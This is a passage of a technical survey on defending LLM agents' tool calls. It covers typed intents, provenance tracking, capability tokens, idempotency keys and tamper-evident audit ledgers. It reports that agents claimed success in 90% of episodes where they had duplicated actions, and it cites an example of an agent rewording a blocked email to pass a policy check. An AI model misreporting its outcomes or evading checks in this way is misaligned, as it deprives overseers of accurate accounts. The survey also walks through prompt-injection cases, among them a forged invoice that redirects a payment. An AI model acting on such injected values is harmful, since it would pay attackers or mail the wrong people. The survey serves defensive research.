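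*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes tests against attacks. The system reduces each proposed tool call to a set of fields with a few possible values, such as whether the action sends data outside or whether an address came from the user. Before deployment, a language model drafts policy rules over these fields. The Z3 solver then searches every possible combination of values for one that the rules would permit but a stated safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Otherwise, administrators review the policy and freeze it, and ordinary code applies it to each call.

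The researchers tested ActGov with four models on two sets of tasks containing prompt injections. On AgentDyn, the more open-ended set, attacks succeeded in 3.6–11.1% of runs without a defence and in at most 0.7% with ActGov. On AgentDojo, the rate fell from 3.1–6.9% to zero. The preprint's claim that ActGov preserves the agents' usefulness is slightly overstated, because three of the four models completed 12 to 14 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks on AgentDojo with ActGov.

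The policies also transferred badly. With rules developed for AgentDojo, the agent completed 10% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, compared with 60% under rules developed for AgentDyn and 77% with no defence. No attacks succeeded, but the policy blocked nearly everything. A company that adds a new kind of operation will probably need to rework its policy too.

The solver's guarantee covers an intent's fields but not whether they are accurate. A language model still fills in some of them, including the one that records where an argument came from. If the model labels an attacker's address as the user's choice, a policy that passed every check can still allow an email to that address.

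### When the email service doesn't answer

Under McCann's allow rule, performing an effect returns a result, but a request that times out returns none. Suppose the broker sends a customer's notice and the provider delivers it, but the reply gets lost and the request times out after 30 seconds. A plain retry would send the customer a second copy, but if the first request had never arrived, giving up would leave the customer with no notice.

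The broker can still send a duplicate email if it checks the Sent folder before retrying. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on simulated services, including a mail service whose Sent folder lags by two minutes. With that lag, a check at 10:00:31 would miss an email the customer already has. Waiting out the lag fixes this, unless the original request is still in a queue. In that case the broker could check at 10:03, find nothing and resend, and the queue could release the original at 10:05.

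Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Any procedure that reads, waits and then decides whether to resend must resend at some point if the original request never ran, or the customer never gets the email. If the original is merely delayed until after that point, the procedure has the same information when it decides, so it still resends and the customer gets two copies. Preventing this requires either a known limit on how long a request can stay in the queue, which few services publish, or a way for the service to recognise a repeat.

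An idempotency key provides that recognition. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give an exact rule for when a retry is justified. Either the provider guarantees that repeating the same operation with the same key has no further effect, or the evidence shows that the original attempt has ended without an effect and can't take effect later. An empty Sent folder doesn't meet either condition. Applied to one customer's email, their analysis gives these numbers of copies:

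| What the broker does after the timeout | Original never ran | Original still in a queue | Original delivered but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resends with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't resend | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row is right in every case. It requires a provider that honours keys, unchanged content, and a first request that carried the key, because a key added later can't protect a request that went out without it. Providers also discard keys eventually, after 24 hours in the contract that Liu and colleagues used, so a retry the next morning might fall within the limit, but one after a weekend would not.

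Agents handle these cases unevenly on their own. Li ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. When only the reply was lost, the leading models duplicated the action in just 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it 56% of the time. Duplicates were less common for actions the agents could not check (13%) than for actions they could (roughly 30%), because agents that could not check usually asked a human operator instead of trusting a misleading answer.

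When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, duplicates from delayed requests fell from 61% to 9% across four models. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the original.

Wording can also lead a model to pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, on four synthetic tasks. It reused the correct key in all 40 attempts, but in only 10 when the prompt also contained an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such mistakes.

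This suggests that the broker should control the key. Li recommends that the surrounding software fix one key per intent and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry. The broker should also compare each new intent with those whose outcome is still unknown. Otherwise, an agent that learns of the timeout could write a new intent with a new key, and the broker would treat it as a second mailing.

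If the provider doesn't accept keys, the broker has no complete solution. In Li's tests, automatic checks before each retry didn't reduce duplicates from delayed requests. Waiting before checking helped but was slow. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got 84% of episodes right and took an average of 50 minutes. Keys that the software attached automatically got 94% right in a minute and a half. Many programming libraries retry failed requests by default, and imitating that behaviour cut the share of episodes with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%. A developer should turn off such retries for any action without a key.

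The receipt must be able to record this uncertainty. After the mailing, it might list 119 message IDs and one customer whose outcome is unknown. Marking that customer "failed" would encourage someone to send the notice again. The receipt should also record that the provider accepted a message rather than delivered it, since an accepted email can still bounce. These facts have to come from the provider's responses, not the agent's summary. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated something.

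### What a correct broker can't fix

A broker applies whatever policy it has. If someone enters a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500, McCann's theorems still hold, and the ledger accurately records refunds that the company never meant to give. A solver could catch the error, but only if somebody had separately written down that refunds must stay below some smaller amount.

Permitted actions can also do harm in combination, as McCann acknowledges. Suppose the email agent is allowed to export account data to a shared folder, create links to that folder and email customers. It exports a list of everyone with an overdue bill, creates a link to it and puts the link in the notice. Each intent complies with the policy, and the person who approves the mailing sees an ordinary link, but all 120 customers can now see who else owes money.

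To catch this, the broker has to consider earlier actions as well as the current one. KAIJU's formula has no term for them, although its clearance service could keep its own history. ActGov has fields for some of them, such as whether the agent has already read sensitive data during the task. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for a system that accumulates the context of a whole session and evaluates each new action against it. With that history, a rule could forbid sending customers a link to any folder that holds other customers' data, but someone would have to anticipate the need for that rule.

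## Whether the values inside an intent can be trusted

Suppose an accounts agent has to pay a supplier's invoice, and someone has altered the PDF so that it shows an attacker's bank account. The agent reads the PDF and writes this intent, which is again invented:

```json
{
  "operation": "pay_invoice",
  "invoice": "INV-2291",
  "recipient_account": "...4471",
  "amount": "4800.00"
}
```

The record has every required field, the account exists, and company policy lets this agent pay invoices of up to £5,000. A broker that checked only those things would allow the payment, even though it is a theft, and the ledger would record it accurately.

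The email and deployment jobs have the same weakness. A prompt injection in a customer's reply could add customer 09931 to the mailing, or a comment on a bug report could supply the digest of a build that an attacker had uploaded.

Checking an intent's form does little to keep untrusted values out of it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, a preprint by Igor Santos-Grueiro, includes 192 test cases in which an agent reads text that an attacker could have written. A schema stopped the agent from calling malicious tools, but in every case the untrusted text still determined fields it should not have controlled.

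### Following a value from its source

The usual remedy is to track provenance, the recorded origin of each value, in three steps.

First, software outside the model labels each piece of data as it arrives. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels. From most to least trusted, they are for constants in the agent's plan, values from the user's request, output from outside tools, and anything a language model extracted from untrusted material. Labels sometimes have to apply to single fields. For example, a company can trust the ID column of its customer table, but customers may have filled in the "company name" column themselves.

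Second, a value made from other values inherits their labels. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give a rule that, without its component for outstanding checks, looks like this:

`merge((O1, t1), (O2, t2)) = (O1 ∪ O2, min(t1, t2))`

`O` is the set of sources behind a value, and `t` is its trust level. A summary that draws on a company policy and a web page has both as sources but takes the web page's lower trust level. When Fan and colleagues stopped tracking sources across steps, security in their controlled tests fell from 100% to 80%, because text could lose its label by passing through another tool. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) stores the links between tool calls as a graph and treats a value as hostile if it can't find the value's source.

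Third, just before execution, the software compares each field's label with what that field requires. Fan and colleagues assign every argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content. A web page may supply the content of an email but not its target. Applied to the three jobs, the check might give these results:

| Field | Where the value came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 119 email recipients | The company's record of who the outage affected | Accept |
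| 1 email recipient | A customer's reply | Reject |
| Part of the email's wording | A customer's description of the fault | Accept as content |
| Deployment target | The user's request | Accept |
| Build digest | A comment on a bug report | Reject |
| Payment account | The supplier's PDF | Reject |

A check that only searched trusted sources for the same characters would wrongly accept the ID in the second row, because customer 09931 also appears in the company's own table. Santos-Grueiro therefore tracks what influenced the choice of a value as well as where its characters came from. This rule is safer but more restrictive, because once a model has read a hostile document, the document could have influenced everything the model writes afterwards.

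### CaMeL and its successors

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two models to limit that influence. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) started from a gap in this design, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address. A line hidden in the notes could make the model return an attacker's address instead. The plan would still be correct, but the document would go to the attacker.

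In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every variable with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their tags. In Willison's example, `send_email` runs without user approval only if the recipient is trusted, and the system can ask the user about an unknown address.

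The reader tags protect confidential data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how they combine. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text derived from both. A broker using such tags could stop the email agent from sending customers a link to a list of overdue bills, provided the link inherited the list's tag.

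The DeepMind researchers say that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and may stop paying attention if the system asks them too many questions.

Later systems mostly try to recover usefulness or close gaps. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model open a variable and read untrusted text, but then restricts what the model can do next. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark that ActGov also used. With policy checks switched off, practical attacks succeeded, so hiding text from the planner was not enough by itself.

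Fan and colleagues built PACT, which uses the argument roles described above. In 17 test scenarios with perfect labels, PACT made no mistakes, while their version of CaMeL stopped every attack but blocked six of nine legitimate actions. This comparison seems unfair to CaMeL because it assumes that CaMeL judges a tool call as a whole. CaMeL's policies can inspect single arguments, as Willison's rule about recipients does.

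PACT performed worse when software had to infer the labels. With the three strongest models, it completed 38–46% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, while the CaMeL version completed 29–31% and agents with no defence completed 46–60%. It blocked all 27 injection tasks, though judging by the reported percentages, only one to three of them succeeded against the undefended agents. On 20 real tools, the software inferred the right provenance only 77.4% of the time, so the labels are a weaker part of the system than the rule that uses them.

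CaMeLoT checks a CaMeL plan before any tool runs, so it can reject the plan at the start rather than partway through. One of its payment rules forbids taking the recipient or the amount from a tainted source. It simplifies loops to keep the check finite, so it may reject some safe plans. Labels can disappear when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

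### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Santos-Grueiro's design, CXI, considers the source of each value, but also what the receiving system will do with it and whether the action should happen at all. For example, a coding agent might read the log of a failed test, which names a broken file. An attacker may be able to write to that log, but the agent needs the file name to do its job.

The file name can enter the intent only through a *typed release*. The model proposes the name, then trusted code converts it to a standard path, checks the path against the repository and issues a release for the `file_path` field only. The same text can't set the operation, the deployment target or the approval status. Even if the log contains the word "approved", the approval field accepts only a reference to a genuine approval record. The agent can quote the log in a comment, but if a bot later acts on that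 comment, the quoted text counts as untrusted again.

A code change needs a different check, because the agent has to base it on the log. CXI authorises the change's exact effect. For a patch, trusted code works out which files would change, from which starting commit, and what each would contain before and after. It rejects some patches, such as those that disable automated tests, add installation scripts or write secrets. An authorised patch can't be reused on another commit. For a database command, the authorisation covers the parsed statement, its parameters, the role it runs under and what it may write.

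The final check uses a record called the action manifest, which contains digests of the evidence for each protected field, the authorised effect and the permission to act. The permission covers retries, batches and timing, so text in a log can't cause a second deployment. The gate verifies everything against the manifest, records in a ledger that the permission has been used, and only then lets the tool run. It refuses any action that has changed since validation.

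CXI has two ways to keep untrusted text away from protected fields. If the company runs the model itself, it can block the model's attention to that text while the model writes a protected field. With a hosted model, one call extracts typed facts from the text. Trusted code, or a separate call that never sees the text, fills in the protected fields. The second method can't show what happens inside the provider's system.

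The tests first measured what models propose when nothing stops them. In one adversarial set, locally run models chose unauthorised field values in 196 of 300 cases. Adding the policy to the prompt reduced this to 67 but did not eliminate the problem.

On AgentDojo, agents safely completed 199 of 720 episodes across six test conditions. Only some conditions used the full check, which admitted 204 actions, none with an unauthorised field, effect or invocation. The total of 199 doesn't separate those conditions from the others, so it can't show how much usefulness the full check costs. The results for coding agents are clearer:

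| Outcome of 400 repository episodes | Number |
|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 231 |
| The system couldn't parse the model's output | 73 |
| No authorisation for the proposed effect | 61 |
| Action authorised and carried out, but task failed | 35 |

No unauthorised action got through here either. This is encouraging, but the design nearly guarantees it, because "unauthorised" means contrary to the written policy, and ordinary code enforces that policy. If the policy wrongly treated a field as trusted, the result wouldn't count as a failure in the tests.

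Writing the policy is a lot of work. The one for these tests covered 149 fields across 24 kinds of outside action, and an audit initially produced 18 findings. One was that the policy accepted approval expressed in ordinary language, which an attacker could write in a log. CXI also assumes that the host computer can be trusted, that every route to an effect passes through the gate, that labels include every possible influence, and that the validators reject anything they can't verify.

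### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives an agent permission for one action at a time. The agent reaches its tools through a wrapper for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. For each proposed call, the wrapper requests a *capability token* from a policy engine. The token is a signed record of the agent, session, action, resource, declared purpose, expiry time and maximum number of calls. A gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call.

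The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

- the system hasn't isolated the agent for earlier suspicious behaviour
- the requested capability exists in the catalogue
- protected arguments have acceptable provenance
- the policy permits the declared purpose
- the agent's trust score is high enough
- the agent has already obtained any prerequisite permissions
- the new permission wouldn't form a forbidden combination with others it holds

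The model supplies the declared purpose, so a manipulated agent can declare an acceptable one. Checking the provenance of arguments does more to stop a false payment. The policy marks some arguments as protected, and the engine rejects a protected value if only untrusted content supports it. If a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and the attacker's account appears nowhere in the user's request or another trusted source, the engine rejects the payment.

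This is a weaker test than CXI's. If the user's request mentions two payees, an injection that swapped them would apparently pass, because both names have trusted support. The published banking policy protects the recipient but not the amount. Unlike CXI's manifest, the token's listed contents don't include the argument values, so the system depends on the trusted wrapper to send the same recipient that the engine checked.

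An attacker who couldn't steal money might still be able to stop an agent from paying anyone by lowering its trust score. An agent starts at 0.8, the minimum for a payment in the published policy, and each denial multiplies its score by 0.7. One denial therefore leaves it at 0.56, too low to make payments. Under the published recovery formula, it would need about 79 normal outcomes to reach 0.8 again.

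Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked AgentDojo tasks and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
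| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

When there were no attacks, AgentCap reduced task completion by 3 to 12 percentage points. The attacks that still succeeded either needed only a text reply, which no check on tool calls can catch, or used an argument or source field that the policy should have marked but didn't.

These results are strong, but each comes from a single run. The researchers fixed the AgentDojo policies before testing, which is good practice. However, they wrote them by hand from descriptions of the tools and the legitimate tasks, and a company can't list every future task in advance. AgentCap also assumes that the policy and its labels are right and that nobody can bypass the wrapper.

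### When the document contains the answer

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that an agent can plan without reading any data from those it can't. An agent can't plan "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", for example, until it knows what the tasks are. A similar problem arises with values when a user wants to pay an invoice, because the account number and amount may appear only in a document from outside. A strict provenance rule will then reject the values because of where they came from, whether the invoice is honest or forged.

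A company can avoid some of these refusals by taking less from the document. The agent could use the invoice only to identify the supplier, while trusted code takes the account number from the company's supplier register and compares the amount with the purchase order. A forged invoice could then direct money only to accounts the company already trusts. This doesn't help when a supplier is new or says it has changed banks, a claim a fraudster would also make.

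The remaining cases go to a person. Kolluri and colleagues estimated how many by counting approvals in completed AgentDojo tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. Basic label tracking reduced this to 32 and FIDES to 19. Their own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, needed roughly 17. Without any approvals, Prudentia could complete 59% of the tasks, compared with 24% for the first agent. Kolluri and colleagues simulated the approvals, assuming that people would accept legitimate actions and stop malicious ones.

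Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but the person also vouches for everything else in the email, including any task hidden in white text at the bottom. For an invoice, it seems safer to ask about the one or two values that failed the check.

To judge those values, the person has to see where each one came from and what the company's own records contain:

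| Field | Proposed value | Source | Company record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | ...4471 | PDF attached to an email received on 6 October | Supplier register: ...0925 |
| Amount | £4,800 | Same PDF | Purchase order: £4,800 |

The screen should make the mismatch in the first row obvious, show the original PDF and the sender's full address, and state which rule stopped the payment. For the mailing, it should list the one customer added from a reply separately from the 119 taken from the outage record. For the deployment, it should show who posted the build digest and which build the team's own release system produced.

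Trusted software has to assemble this screen from the labels, because a manipulated agent might describe the new account as a routine update. Kolluri and colleagues also recommend showing labels and origins, since an attacker can't alter the labels, but they leave the screen's design to future work. If the person phones the supplier, the number should come from the register, because a forged invoice may well list the attacker's.

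## What auditors can establish from typed intents and from freeform calls

Suppose the outage notice has gone out to 120 customers, and a week later an auditor wants to know whether the company handled it properly. If the agent sent it by running a script, the log might contain this:

```
2026-10-14 14:02:11  agent-mailer  run: python send_notice.py --segment outage
2026-10-14 14:02:19  agent-mailer  exit 0: "Done. 120 messages sent."
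```

With a broker, the ledger would contain four linked entries, shortened here:

```
intent    8e21...  send_customer_email, 120 customer IDs, content 9c4e..., key 5d0c..., from agent-mailer
verdict   8e21...  escalate, policy v14, rule "more than 50 recipients"
approval  8e21...  accepted by m.osei, 13:58
receipt   8e21...  attempt 1, 119 provider message IDs, 1 outcome unknown
```

Both records are invented. The auditor could get these answers from them:

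| Question | Shell log | Typed record |
|---|---|---|
| Who received what? | Unclear without the script, the message text and the customer table as they were at 14:02 | 120 listed customers, and the stored text that matches the digest |
| Who approved it? | No answer | m.osei, who accepted this exact intent |
| Which policy applied? | No answer | Version 14, the rule on mailings to more than 50 people |
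| Was it a retry? | The log shows one run, but the script may have retried inside it | No, this was the first attempt under this key |
| Did it arrive? | No answer, because "120 sent" is the script's own count | The provider accepted 119 messages, which doesn't prove delivery, and one is unknown |

The script printed 120 because it went through its loop 120 times, even though one request timed out.

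Part of this gap comes from careless logging. A better script could save the text, log each recipient and keep the provider's responses. Auditors could then answer the first and last questions about as well as they can from the typed record. The log would still contain nothing about approval or policy, because the script never dealt with either.

The broker sends the email to the recipients listed in the typed intent, so the intent accurately records whom the email was sent to, whereas the command line in the freeform call names only a script.

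### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, a preprint that argues for treating auditability as a basic design requirement, divide an audit's conclusion into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the record, with two metrics:

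| Property | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action coverage rate*: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity*: average share of the needed fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Lifecycle phase coverage*: share of phases, such as attempts, refusals and approvals, that the record shows. *Gap burden*: total length of the missing phases |
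| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | *Structural policy decidability rate*: share of rules that the record can settle. *Audit detection latency*: time from a violation to its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Attribution completeness*: share of actions with a full chain back to the person who started them. *Attribution chain depth*: average length of the recovered chain |
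| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | *Integrity strength*: a level from 0 to 3. *Verification cost*: time needed to check the whole record |

The first pair shows why action coverage isn't enough on its own. Suppose an auditor needs six fields to reconstruct a mailing: the account, recipients, text, time, requester and outcome. The shell log shows that the script ran, so its action coverage is 100%. But it reliably records only the time and the requester, so its record fidelity is 2/6, or 33%.

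Lifecycle coverage matters because an action can look harmless on its own. In an example from the preprint, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent rewords it and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only the final email, the auditor can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent changed the wording to get past a rule. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the metric, since a phase missing from the log may never have happened. Explicit markers for the start and end of each phase would help.

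A run counts as auditable if it meets minimum standards for seven of the ten metrics. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how convenient the audit is, not whether it is possible. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the preprint has no advice on how to choose them, so the standard for "auditable" can differ widely between companies.

### One missing field

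Take the rule "no external mail without approval". To apply it, an auditor needs to know that the agent sent an email, whether any recipient was outside the company, and whether someone approved it. In the preprint, such a check has three possible results: comply, violate or undecidable. Proposition 1 concerns the third:

`if a rule needs field f, and no relevant entry contains f, the result is undecidable`

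The shell log has no approval field, so the result for the outage notice is undecidable. The same is true of every other email in the log and every other rule that depends on approval, such as one about production deployments. Recording more commands, or more output from each command, would not change this.

The proof takes a few lines, because the preprint defines a decidable rule as one whose required fields all appear in the record. Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep. It is more useful as a design test, since a company can check before launch that the schema has every field its rules require.

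If the ledger has an approval field and it is empty for an external email, the auditor can conclude that the email broke the rule. If the log has no approval field, the auditor can't conclude this, because someone may have approved the email in a chat that nobody recorded.

The definition seems slightly too strict. If every recipient was a member of staff, the email complied whether or not anyone approved it, yet the result would still be undecidable under the proposition. This undecidability is also much milder than the kind in Rice's theorem, because adding a field to the schema removes it for all future entries.

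The proposition covers only *structural* rules, which software can check by comparing fields. A rule such as "don't disclose anything that could identify a customer" depends on what the text means, and Nian and colleagues leave open how far auditors could ever check such rules mechanically from a record.

### The evidence in *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies. One uses Agent Audit, a program that searches source code for security flaws without running it. In six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it reported 617 findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They reason that a project that hasn't met basic security requirements is unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

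That is plausible, but the measure is indirect, and the 617 findings are probably not 617 real flaws. Only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated triage classified 615 of its 680 raw findings as likely false positives. That is a reason for caution, although the rate may not carry over to the six projects because many of those false positives came from OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its plugins.

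The runtime study, which tested Aegis, is more relevant to brokers. Aegis intercepts a tool call before it runs, scans the arguments for signs of risk, applies the policy, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It writes a signed record of each decision. Across 14 agent frameworks, it blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were under about 23 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the added delay.

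Aegis works on ordinary tool calls rather than typed intents, so a company could add approvals, policy verdicts and protected records to freeform calls without designing a closed list of operations. This would fill two of the gaps in the shell log for the outage notice. The record would still show only that m.osei approved `python send_notice.py`, not whether m.osei approved the text and the 120 recipients.

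The third study is about what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Its method, implicit execution tracing, slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six cooperating agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was 21.5–24.5%, against 0–4.2% for the baselines. If this is plain accuracy, it is about what guessing among four to six agents would give, but the baselines scored well below that, which suggests a stricter measure. Knowing which agent wrote the notice doesn't establish who received or approved it.

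Nian and colleagues developed all three tools themselves, and they haven't carried out a complete audit of any one system. Their studies support the claim that detailed, protected records can be kept with acceptable overhead, but don't test whether auditors reach better conclusions from such records.

### Protecting the record

If an administrator can open the ledger and change "approved by: none" to "approved by: m.osei", the typed record proves very little. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels:

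| Level | What an auditor can show | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing about later changes | Anyone with write access can alter an entry unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The storage doesn't let users delete or reorder entries | If the storage fails or its administrator bypasses it, the entries themselves don't reveal a change |
| 2: hash-chained | The entries still match a later hash that someone has kept | A person who controls every copy can rewrite an entry and recompute all the later hashes |
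| 3: signed | The holder of a particular key vouched for the entries, which an outsider can verify | The key's holder, or a thief, can sign false entries |

In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the one before:

`digest(n) = SHA-256(entry(n), digest(n−1))`

If someone changes the approver in entry 812, that entry's digest changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 813. The protection has to be in place from the start, because a company that signs a year-old log today can show that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was accurate or intact before.

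Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system with these layers and measured each one. Every event has eight fields:

1. the action the model proposed
2. the policy checks and their verdicts
3. any human approval
4. what actually ran
5. what changed as a result
6. the material the agent had read
7. the versions of the agent's code and tools
8. any other agent that had delegated the task

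The shell log of the outage notice has the fourth field and a poor version of the fifth.

The recorder converts each event to a canonical form, adds it to a hash chain and groups every 100 events into a batch. It builds a Merkle tree by combining the batch's digests in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one digest, the root, remains. To prove that the outage notice is in the batch, the company needs to supply about seven other digests instead of the other 99 events. The recorder then combines the root with the previous batch's value and publishes the result on a public blockchain, where the company can't replace it unnoticed.

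Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events in ten places and counted how often a check noticed:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and public anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

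The chain did not detect changes to the final event because no later entry held its digest. The last row covers a company that shows one history to its auditor and another to its customer. Each version is consistent on its own, so an auditor needs something outside the log to compare the log with.

The full system added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Preparing the blockchain entry took about 30 milliseconds per batch. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 512 bytes per event, a run with a thousand events would take up half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would take up half a terabyte daily. A mailing would need more than 512 bytes, since 120 customer IDs alone take up over 1,000.

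Publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the fees the researchers assumed. Most companies probably don't need either network. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend write-once storage for internal audits, and say that a shared transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides already agree on an auditor. A public blockchain makes sense for organisations that can't agree on whom to trust. The researchers didn't test the alternatives.

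The researchers also tested how easily an investigator could find relevant events in each log. In a simulated prompt-injection incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 events, only one of them relevant (a precision of 0.013). A search for delegated actions returned 13 events, also with one relevant (0.077). Looking up the corresponding fields in the structured log returned only the relevant events. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of the structured log, because the researchers planted the failures, wrote the queries and compared their system with a simple keyword search, which a competent investigator would refine after seeing 79 results.

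Detailed records create a privacy problem because the ledger shows which customers had an outage. Agent Flight Recorder keeps only digests and basic metadata in the protected log and encrypts the full content with a separate key for each event. The company can give the auditor the key for one email without exposing the rest. But if the company loses the encrypted content, the digest proves only that a record once existed.

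None of these protections ensures that an entry is true. If an attacker controls the computer that writes the ledger, the chain and the signatures will preserve whatever the attacker writes.

### Testing old intents against a new rule

A typed ledger can also show how a proposed rule would have treated past actions. Here are three invented entries, with the recipient lists reduced to counts:

```json
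{"entry": 811, "operation": "send_customer_email", "recipients": 120, "approved_by": "m.osei", "policy": "v14"}
{"entry": 846, "operation": "send_customer_email", "recipients": 40, "approved_by": null, "policy": "v14"}
{"entry": 902, "operation": "send_customer_email", "recipients": 12, "approved_by": null, "policy": "v14"}
```

The company is considering changing version 14 to lower the approval limit from 50 recipients to 25 and to forbid service notices to any customer with an open complaint.

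| Entry | Approval above 25 recipients | No notices to customers with an open complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 811 | Complies | Undecidable |
| 846 | Would have needed approval | Undecidable |
| 902 | Complies | Undecidable |

A short program can fill in the first column for a year of entries in seconds, so the company would know how many more approvals to expect. McCann used the same procedure on the simulated refunds. The second column is undecidable because no entry records complaints. The company could look up the 172 customers today, but complaints may have opened or closed since the emails went out. Unless the complaints system keeps its history, the broker would have to start recording with each intent whether the customer has an open complaint.

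According to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), the commercial products Styra and Permit.io can do something similar for ordinary access control, replaying past authorisation decisions against changed rules. An agent's decision is harder to replay because the policy in force combines the model version, the prompt template, the available tools, the approval policy and the release configuration. Of these, the entries above record only the approval policy, so auditors can use them to test a new approval limit but not a new prompt.

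With a freeform log, somebody first has to extract the recipients and amounts. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each stored run once and write a prose account of about 1,100 tokens, without being given the rules that would be checked later. A second copy of the same model then checked new rules using only that account.

On 900 runs from three benchmarks, this method was significantly more accurate than rereading the full log for four of eight sets of rules, and the other four showed no significant difference. For the longest logs, checking eight rules took 45,000–50,000 tokens per run instead of 240,000. Companies with large archives of freeform logs can therefore test new rules at a reasonable cost.

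The results also support typed fields. When the logs recorded each tool call's arguments, a simple script that listed them beat the model's account on rules about single actions. On the airline and retail tasks, the script had an AUC of 0.963 and the account 0.938, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. The model also left out information that a schema would require. Of 611 audited actions, only 71% appeared in the prose accounts together with their recipient, amount or file.

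However, the script scored only 0.48 on the rule "no email to a recipient the user didn't mention", while the prose account scored 0.84. The script's list left out the user's messages, so it had nothing to compare the recipients with. A broker's ledger would fail in the same way if it stored only intents, so it also needs a link to the user's original request.

### What freeform logs preserve

The strongest point in favour of freeform calls is that code can contain detail that an intent leaves out. Suppose the outage affected every customer in the north, and the script selected its recipients like this:

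```sql
SELECT id, email FROM customers WHERE region = 'north' AND plan = 'basic'
```

An auditor who reads this line can see that the agent left out the premium customers. The typed intent lists 120 valid IDs, with no sign that anyone is missing, so an auditor reading it would have to compare the list with the outage records to find the mistake.

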